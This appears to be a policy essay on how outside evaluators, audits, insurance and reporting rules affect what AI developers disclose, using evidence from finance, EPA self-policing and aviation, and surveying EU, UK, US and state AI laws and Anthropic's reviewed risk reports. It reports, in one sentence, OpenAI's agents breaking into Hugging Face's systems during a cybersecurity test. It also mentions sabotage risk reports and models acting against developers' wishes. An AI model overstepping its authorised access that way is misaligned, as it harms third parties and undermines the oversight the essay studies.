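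Another explanation is that secretive companies deliberately stay below the limit. Breuer and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the shortfall starts at about €1 million of assets, far below the €4.84 million limit. Their two comparisons have different weaknesses but similar results, with disclosure by unregulated companies falling by roughly 5% when disclosure by regulated ones rises by 10%.

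AI laws that apply only to the largest developers could have the same effect on smaller ones. Its strength would depend on how much one company's evidence reveals about another's system. If a test shows that one model can help with cyberattacks, a regulator learns something about similar models. The regulator learns much less from a record of one company's training errors about whether another company made the same mistake, so the second company would have less of an excuse for silence.

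### Does overlap decide the direction?

Frenkel and colleagues' overlap result predicts crowding out when an outsider is more likely to find evidence that the company already holds. Analysts fit this condition fairly well, because a company usually knows its own prospects before an analyst does. Companies also reacted more to losing an analyst who researched them than to losing one who mostly researched their industry. This comparison is only weak support for the overlap result, however, because a more informative analyst is a bigger loss in any case.

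The German companies need a different explanation, because everyone knows that a business has some idea of its own finances, so nobody can mistake its silence for a lack of evidence. It presumably stays silent because disclosure would harm it, for example by helping competitors. In the costly-disclosure model, a company has less reason to disclose when outside information is published regardless of what it does, whether or not that information overlaps with its own.

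The stress tests contradict the simple prediction. The supervisors published exactly what the banks already knew, so the overlap was complete, yet the banks disclosed more. Bischof and Daske attribute this to the first disclosure being the most expensive, because a bank has to build a system for collecting the figures. Suppose disclosure costs 0.1, including 0.07 to build the system. The threshold in the costly-disclosure model is twice the cost, so banks below 0.2 don't disclose. Once a test has forced every bank to build the system, disclosure costs only 0.03 and the threshold drops to 0.06.

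A stress test also shows investors that a bank has the figures. If the bank later stops reporting them, investors can't assume it never collected them. Published figures also soon go out of date, which gives the bank something new to disclose.

Overlap between an outsider's work and the company's seems to affect disclosure, but it doesn't alone determine whether disclosure rises or falls. A company has a reason to disclose less when an outsider, such as an analyst, regularly does that work for it. If the outsider instead makes the company assemble its own records, the company is able to disclose more and has one less excuse not to. Evidence from three financial settings can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that AI evaluators should require developers to keep and submit records, as well as testing models themselves.

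### Polluters that report themselves

Unlike analysts and credit bureaus, environmental inspectors can impose fines, and the evidence here is about a company's own violations. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy to encourage companies to look for violations and report them. As Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the agency reduces or waives civil penalties if a facility finds a violation through a documented self-audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days.

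The discount applies only to the part of an American environmental fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. The other part takes back whatever the company saved by not controlling its pollution.

Suppose a company has failed to file some paperwork, and the fine would be 50 for seriousness plus 1 for the money it saved. If it reports the violation, it pays only the 1. If it stays silent and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it, it pays about 10 on average, so it reports. Now suppose another company has avoided buying expensive equipment, and its fine would be 50 plus 40. Reporting would cost it 40 and silence only 18 on average, so it stays silent unless the chance of detection rises above 44%. In terms of Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting, the policy cuts the penalty for reporting by a much larger share when the violation saved little money, while inspections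 raise the expected penalty for silence in both cases.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, assembled a comprehensive data set on the policy and found that enforcement made facilities more likely to report themselves. They also found that regulators have to devote substantial resources to enforcement if they want companies to take part. A low penalty for reporting is evidently not enough without a credible threat of detection. Companies must document an audit to get the reduced penalty, so these reports are also some of the only evidence outside the laboratory on whether companies will look for bad news about themselves.

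The main weakness of this result is that regulators don't inspect at random. If they focus on facilities they suspect, those facilities have more violations to report, and would probably report more even if inspections did not make them more willing to. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by assigning plants to auditors by lottery, but it did not measure voluntary reports.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that didn't use it but were found to have broken an environmental law in the same period.

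The choice of comparison group may explain this. Companies caught breaking the law have probably been inspected unusually often, since inspections are how regulators catch many of them. Suppose inspectors visit half of all companies, and a visit doubles the share that report themselves from 4% to 8%. Two-thirds of the companies that report themselves will then have been visited. If 90% of the comparison group has also been visited, inspections will appear to discourage reporting even though they double it. The study is therefore a reason for caution about Short and Toffel's result, but not strong evidence against it.

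Studies agree more about what companies report. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* finds that companies used the policy more for failures to file required reports than for serious violations of emission limits or permits, and that large companies used it more than small ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) likewise suggests that companies leave out significant violations because the policy offers them unfavorable terms.

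An AI regulator could see the same pattern if it offered a discount for reporting but still made developers bear the full cost of delaying a release. Developers would report small problems and keep quiet about any that might stop the release. EPA inspectors also work for the agency that imposes the fines. An AI evaluator that only publishes its findings, or has to negotiate with a developer over what to publish, would pose a weaker threat and probably prompt fewer reports.

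### A neutral recipient for pilots' reports

In 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and crashed into a mountain. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had learned of United's experience but had no way to pass it on to other airlines.

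The FAA first responded by starting its own reporting scheme in May 1975. According to *FAA History Lesson* (2008), which quotes the agency's official chronology, a pilot or controller who promptly reported an unsafe incident would not face disciplinary action, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

Pilots didn't trust the FAA's reporting scheme. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an account from the later reporting system, notes that it is hard for people to admit mistakes to an authority that can punish them. The scheme's exceptions probably made this worse, because the FAA itself would decide whether a mistake counted as reckless. In an interview with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, Linda Connell of NASA recalled that the scheme had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union had told the FAA that if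 it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports.

The union suggested NASA, which researched aviation as well as space but had no power over pilots' licences. The FAA and NASA signed an agreement on August 15, 1975. According to *Aviation Safety Report System* (2010), it made NASA responsible for receiving and analysing the reports, and the new system was to protect the anonymity of the reporter and everyone else involved. The Aviation Safety Reporting System started work in April 1976. The FAA paid for most of it and still offered limited immunity.

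*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* reports that the number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots. Going from nothing to thousands of reports suggests a very large effect, but there is no comparison group. The FAA also agreed to hand the reports over to NASA only three and a half months after its own scheme began, so some pilots may have been waiting for the replacement.

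It is also impossible to tell which change mattered most. NASA received the reports instead of the FAA, reporters became anonymous, and Connell recalled that the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on making the immunity "really strong". The first scheme had also offered immunity, so immunity alone was probably not enough. But NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes programmes that some airlines now run themselves, in which pilots report to their employer and the FAA again provides limited immunity. If pilots use these programmes as readily as NASA's, a neutral recipient may be less important than a credible promise not to punish.

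Immunity also gives pilots a selfish reason to report. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude doesn't know whether the FAA noticed, and filing a report takes little effort and offers protection in case it did. Some of the growth in reports may therefore come from a greater fear of being caught, as with polluters, rather than greater trust in NASA.

### Receiving reports and running tests

NASA's role is very different from an AI evaluator's because it doesn't test pilots or inspect aircraft and relies only on what people choose to tell it. In the self-reporting condition, a tester makes silence riskier by raising the chance of detection, whereas a neutral recipient reduces the drawbacks of reporting. The aviation record therefore can't show whether independent tests crowd out disclosure. It does show that people may withhold evidence from a regulator and give it to someone else, even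 when they know that the lessons will eventually reach the regulator.

Near-miss reports in aviation come from individuals. A pilot who files one loses little if the airline is embarrassed, but an AI company that discloses a training error embarrasses itself. The pilot is more like an engineer at the company who notices the error. A neutral recipient for engineers' reports could be useful, especially if managers would rather not look into the problem.

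Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can describe an incident without revealing who was involved. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a detailed description of a training error could easily identify the company and perhaps the team. Anonymous reports are also of limited use to a regulator deciding whether to approve a particular system. The regulator can use them to decide what to ask every developer, but not as evidence against a particular one.

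If the same evaluator received confidential reports and tested models, engineers might worry that a report would lead to a test of their own model, and hold back as pilots did with the FAA. Having a separate body receive the reports would avoid this, and the tester would still give the company itself a reason to disclose problems.

In the table below, a design's strength means how well it isolates the outsider's effect on disclosure, not how closely its setting resembles AI.

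| Setting | Type of outsider | Type of disclosure | Direction | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies losing an analyst (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | Private analyst who leaves | Companies' own profit forecasts | More after the outsider leaves, which implies crowding out | Strong: closures unrelated to the company, matched comparison |
| American companies gaining analysts (Anantharaman and Zhang) | Private analysts who arrive | Companies' own forecasts and similar guidance | No clear change | Weak: analysts choose companies, and those that stop disclosing drop out |
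| European banks (Bischof and Daske) | Supervisor that has banks' figures published | The same details in later reports | More | Moderate: timing fits, but supervisors chose the banks |
| German companies (Breuer and colleagues) | Competitors that must publish | Accounts of exempt or lightly regulated companies | Less | Moderate: two imperfect comparisons agree |
| American polluters (Short and Toffel; *Corporate self-policing and the environment*) | Regulator's inspectors | Companies' own violations | More in one study, no effect in the other | Weak to moderate: inspections not random, comparison group doubtful |
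| American aviation | Neutral recipient of reports | Individuals' reports of incidents | More | Weak: no comparison group, several changes at once |

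## The rules under which AI developers submit evidence

In December 2026, AI developers in the EU, the UK and the US can generally release a model without a regulator's approval. In the litigation models, an evaluator gives such companies a new reason to test, but only if a bad finding could harm them. The rules differ most in the consequences of a bad finding and in whether the evaluator works for the government or the developer.

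### Evaluators that work for governments

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the broadest powers. They cover general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could do so. Developers have to test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't.

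Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a developer's model if that information isn't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the model may pose a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

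The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the Commission had a 30% chance of discovering an omitted bad result and would then impose the maximum, the expected fine would be €180 million. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, the company should disclose the result if doing so costs less than that.

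Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information is inadequate, so a developer can sometimes avoid an evaluation by submitting a full file. But an alarming result in the file could also prompt one. A developer is least likely to be evaluated if its file looks complete and contains nothing alarming, and a developer with something to hide would try to produce such a file. Evaluating some models at random would make it harder to hide problems this way, but Article 92 doesn't obviously allow it.

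A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what developers should submit. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each new model, with their test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They also include random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. This prevents developers from showing only flattering answers, though they could still leave out a whole test. In many cases signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. The AI Office must protect confidential information in the reports, and the public sees at most a summary.

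The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rely on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release. The government chooses and pays the testers, and the developer decides how much to show them. A developer that refuses breaks no law, although it might lose some goodwill and have an embarrassing omission in its next system card.

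Developers risk little by being candid under these agreements, because neither institute can fine them or block a release, and developers can use the findings to fix problems before launch. But the institutes can't make a developer answer a question, and an institute that upsets a company might lose access to its next model.

New York launched a state testing programme in November 2026, run by a research centre at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre can therefore challenge a company's published claims but not expose what the company has withheld. Detailed results give the centre more to dispute, so the programme could slightly discourage companies from publishing them unless the centre also criticises vague disclosures.

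### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly relies on developers to report on themselves. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

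Developers submit some evidence only to the state of California. They regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, and they must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law exempts these documents from public records requests, so developers risk less by being candid. The law also protects whistleblowers.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour. With the same 30% chance of discovery, the fine alone would make disclosure worthwhile only if disclosing cost the company less than $300,000. The fine adds very little to the cost of getting caught, which would also include bad publicity and lawsuits.

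SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises to run a particular test before every release therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" testing. The law makes frameworks more common, but it could also make them vaguer as companies learn this.

Many serious incidents fall outside the duty to report. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar for reporting as high. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A developer could probably have kept a similar incident from the state without breaking this part of the law.

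New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gives developers less time to see whether anyone else notices an incident before they have to report it.

### Auditors that developers hire

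California added rules for auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called "independent verification organizations" (verifiers). It is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, although *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August essay in AI Frontiers, says that it failed.

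Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, and a developer that does hire one can choose and pay the auditor itself. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) allows verifiers to accept payment at market rates but not payment that depends on the result. An auditor may still hope for repeat business. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work or seeking a job with the company during an audit.

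The audit report goes to the developer, and neither law requires the developer to show it to the state. Verifiers must send the state an annual report, but it covers their methods, funding and governance, not what they found at each company. A developer could therefore commission an audit and keep the report private if it disliked the result, much as English claimants can with a doctor's report.

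The text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. If the developer does share the audit report, a regulator that tends to overlook missing evidence, like the receivers in the laboratory experiments, would have a list of what to ask for.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought the preparations forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. The order puts no new duties on developers, but it asks officials and outside experts to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and having them check the documents that SB 53 requires.

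The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says they include mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would also license verifiers, consider assigning them to companies, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours. These are proposals for the legislature, which could start considering new bills on 7 December.

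The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The AI Frontiers essay describes a voluntary pilot in Connecticut, where the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them.

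The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says the bill would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which could block much of what California's experts recommended.

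A June draft would have required verifiers to report to the government as well as the developer. According to a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, developers would have had to give verifiers sufficient access to company materials, and verifiers would have had to send their audits to CAISI. Developers would also have had to report any potential hazard their verifier found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These requirements would have made it harder for developers to hide a bad audit, but would have given them a stronger reason to look for a verifier that wouldn't find much.

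Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a weaker promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed a White House accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and political trouble.

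### What an audit is worth in court

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more in return for an audit than the final law does. One early version let a developer defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that its system was certified. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a later, weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise. The final law says only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but it might let courts count an audit in the company's favour.

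An audit can also make a company's position worse. If the auditor finds a flaw and the company doesn't fix it, the report shows that the company knew. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their records for at least ten years, so the company can't destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. Pfaff and Sanchirico described the same problem for polluters.

Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over a system to cost it 100 on average. An audit has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that is too expensive to fix, which would raise the expected cost to 150. If a clean audit lowers the expected cost only from 100 to 90, the average with an audit is 108, so the developer avoids one. If a clean audit lowers it to 50, the average is 80 and the developer wants one. In this example, even a free audit is worthwhile only if a clean result would save the developer more than about 21.

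Stronger protection from liability would attract more developers to certification, but it would also weaken their reason to prevent harm, because certified companies would pay less for the damage they caused. Protection may also not be worth much to developers. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that under current American law, developers are liable only if they fail to take well-established precautions that would provably have prevented the harm. A company that faces few successful lawsuits has little reason to open its records in exchange for protection from them.

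SB 813 refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the company passed. A court could read this as giving some credit to any developer that submitted to an audit, which would encourage developers to be audited even when they don't know what the auditor will find. However, anyone suing the developer would presumably ask for the audit report.

Auditors also worry about being sued. In England, experts became wary of joint work after losing their immunity from lawsuits. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft federal bill would have shielded verifiers from liability. That protection might help them report bad news without fearing a lawsuit from the developer, but if it also covered careless work, it would remove one of the few penalties for missing a danger.

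### Who should hire the evaluator

Advocates of private verifiers argue that governments lack expertise. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped write the California recommendations, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes.

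Dean Ball, who has compared his approach to bank supervision, proposes a version that developers could choose to join, whereas Hadfield's proposal would require them to take part. Ball sees legal protection as the main attraction for developers. As *Liability for misuse of models* explains, a developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

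Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its flexibility. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill because it would license organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This is an advantage because tests of AI systems go out of date quickly. But a verifier that is free to choose its methods can also choose ones that suit its clients.

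The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An auditor known for strictness could lose business to a lenient one, so competition might improve auditors' service to developers without improving safety. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported illegal pollution as legal, which supports this objection.

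Evaluators can feel this pressure even if they take no fee. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. Stan also notes that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. An evaluator that can't afford such an inquiry on its own depends on the company's willingness to support it, though the credits don't show that METR softened its findings.

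Fathom, a non-profit that has turned Ball's idea into model legislation, replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. This would work well for failures that happen often and in public. But catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier could pass dangerous systems for years without anything going wrong. The government would need to repeat a random sample of the verifiers' tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and revoke licences based on the results.

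The state could also assign verifiers to companies, as the California experts suggest considering. Developers could still pay for verification through a fee, but a verifier would gain no business by pleasing them. Supporters of regulatory markets might answer that assignment removes the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The state could preserve some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers whose results proved accurate, though it would need enough expertise to judge their accuracy.

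Some critics doubt that the auditors are ready. BSA, a software industry group, argued that SB 813 was premature because governments should decide where verification is necessary before creating a system to regulate verifiers. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, supports outside assessment but says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. A poor test could do harm if a developer used a passing result to justify submitting less of its own evidence.

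### Insurance instead of auditors

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An auditor that misses a danger may lose some reputation, but an insurer has to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to judge the risk correctly. An insurer can also offer a lower price to developers that show good evidence, so a developer that shows nothing would pay more. This price difference rewards disclosure in much the same way as unravelling.

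LawAI adds that insurers can invest in safety when their customers don't have enough reason to. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from all of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would have a reason to pay for better tests or to tell one developer about a fault it had seen at another.

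The main reply is that insurers can't observe the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers don't know which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' claims about their safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that several large insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes.

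CSIS mainly describes businesses that use AI. Frontier developers are much easier to examine because there are so few of them, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that didn't open its records. The harder problem is that a disaster could cost more than an insurer owns. An insurer that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to distinguish between a very large disaster and an even larger one.

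Trout (2024) addresses this by having the government provide the cover. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, and some of the money would fund safety research. But because Trout recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing used, two developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if one submitted excellent evidence and the other none. A discount for verified evidence would fix this, but someone would have to verify the evidence, which raises the question of who hires the evaluator again.

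### How the rules compare

Executive Order N-9-26 isn't in this table because it puts no duties on developers.

| Rule and status | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | What the developer hands over, and to whom | What refusal costs | What candour costs or earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | The Commission; developers also hire evaluators under the Code | Model reports, incident reports and, on demand, documents and model access, to the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | A full file may avert an evaluation, but an alarming result may prompt one |
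| UK and US agreements (voluntary) | The government | Agreed access to models, to the institutes | No legal penalty | Free tests and private feedback |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No evaluator required | Frameworks and risk summaries, to the public; incidents and internal risks, to the state in confidence | Up to $1 million per violation | Specific promises add legal risk |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (signed; not yet operating) | The developer | Evidence for an optional audit, to the auditor, which reports to the developer | Nothing | A clean audit may help in court, but a known flaw may hurt |
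| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | An independent auditor, probably hired by the developer | Evidence for a yearly audit, to the auditor | Breach of state law | Depends on who can read the audit |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No evaluator required | Frameworks and model reports, to the public; incidents, to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Little time to wait and see |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | Typically the developer | Evidence for a certificate, to the verifier | No certificate | A certificate helps in court |
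| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Frameworks and incident reports, to the government; company materials, to the verifier | Fines, up to $1 million a day in the June draft | Under the June draft, hazards the verifier found would reach the government |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer, as far as the published terms show | Evidence for an external auditor | No legal penalty | Mostly a matter of reputation |

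According to the models, the EU rules should increase submission the most. Developers have a duty to test, the Commission can send its own evaluators, and misleading it could be very expensive. In the self-reporting example, a duty to test and an evaluator worked best together. The Code's standard report format may also help, since European banks kept publishing figures after a stress test had made them assemble the data. However, a developer could still satisfy the duty with weak tests if the AI Office rarely checked them.

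The British and American agreements probably do little to discourage disclosure, because developers face no penalty for sharing a bad result, but they also do little to punish silence. The models imply that developers would share evidence that helps them get useful feedback and withhold training records that the institutes couldn't discover. Developers may also rely on an institute's free test instead of running their own when it is as good.

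California's laws encourage disclosure in some ways and discourage it in others. SB 53 requires developers to submit some evidence, and confidential reporting makes it easier for them to be candid about incidents and internal risks. But the fines are small and the definition of incidents is narrow, so developers risk little by staying quiet. SB 813 may attract developers that expect to pass an audit and deter those that suspect a flaw, unless courts give generous credit just for having been audited.

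Compulsory audits in Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act if it passes, would stop developers from opting out of evaluation altogether. The audits would increase the evidence submitted most if the auditor reported to the government and developers couldn't choose the auditor. A developer that can choose its auditor may give a lot of evidence to one that makes little use of it.

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 gives AI developers a fixed reduction in penalties for reporting their own violations, as the EPA gives polluters. In the example of a developer deciding whether to look for a danger, lowering the penalty for reporting was the simplest way to make looking worthwhile. Regulators can be lenient case by case, but a developer deciding whether to search old training runs for mistakes can't count on leniency.

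## What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers publish a lot that no law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI release system cards with new models, and Anthropic also writes risk reports that cover models it uses only internally. Outsiders normally see only the published version, but METR has read private versions of several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews are therefore rare evidence of what a developer leaves out and what it changes when someone else reads the draft.

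### Reports that an outsider has reviewed

Anthropic began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The company published it with an internal review and a review by METR, which agreed that the risk was very low. METR distinguished its review from a full assessment, in which it would build its own case about the risk. A reviewer mostly tests the developer's argument, so it can easily miss a danger the developer never raised.

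Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version dated 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers both. METR found that the March version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

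METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued in one section that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought the evidence for it was inadequate. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A single answer can matter in a small survey, and a reader who saw only the summary would have been unlikely to notice the mistake.

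METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, made up for Anthropic's weak evidence. A regulator that cared only about the conclusion would have had no reason to ask Anthropic for better evidence, so outside evaluation could start to crowd out developer disclosure.

Anthropic planned changes to the section, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the section's conclusion inadequately supported. These before-and-after versions are among the most useful evidence in the AI record because the developer, model and argument stay the same. They can't show how Anthropic would have written the original if it had expected no reviewer. It might have taken less care, or more because nobody else would catch its mistakes.

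### Two versions of one estimate

Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers models that act against their developers' wishes, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July and that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

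Outsiders reviewed the report anyway. METR's *Updates* lists METR's reviews of two sections, dated 20 October and 5 November. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the weapons chapter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. When METR's first review appeared, the information in the report was three months old, and Anthropic had finished training at least one more internal model.

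The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI made the work significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

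The public wording gave the more reassuring half of an uncertain estimate. Nothing in it was false, but this is a mild kind of selective disclosure. The omission became known only because METR could read both versions.

### A finding without most of its evidence

METR also did its own study of the acceleration, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves.

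METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

The study gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also reported that three internal models had finished training between July and October. People who followed only Anthropic's launches would have underestimated what the company already had.

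Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

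Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a better argument than trade secrecy alone, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead. Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell how much each motive mattered.

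Anthropic has been fairly open that outside access partly replaces publication. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. This access would crowd out disclosure only if Anthropic would otherwise have published the material itself, which seems unlikely for most of what it redacted. The risk of crowding out is greater for evidence that a company could publish without much harm, since the company can now point to METR's verdict instead.

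METR's table could help a regulator with the power to demand documents decide where to look. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, so the regulator might still have to ask fairly broad questions.

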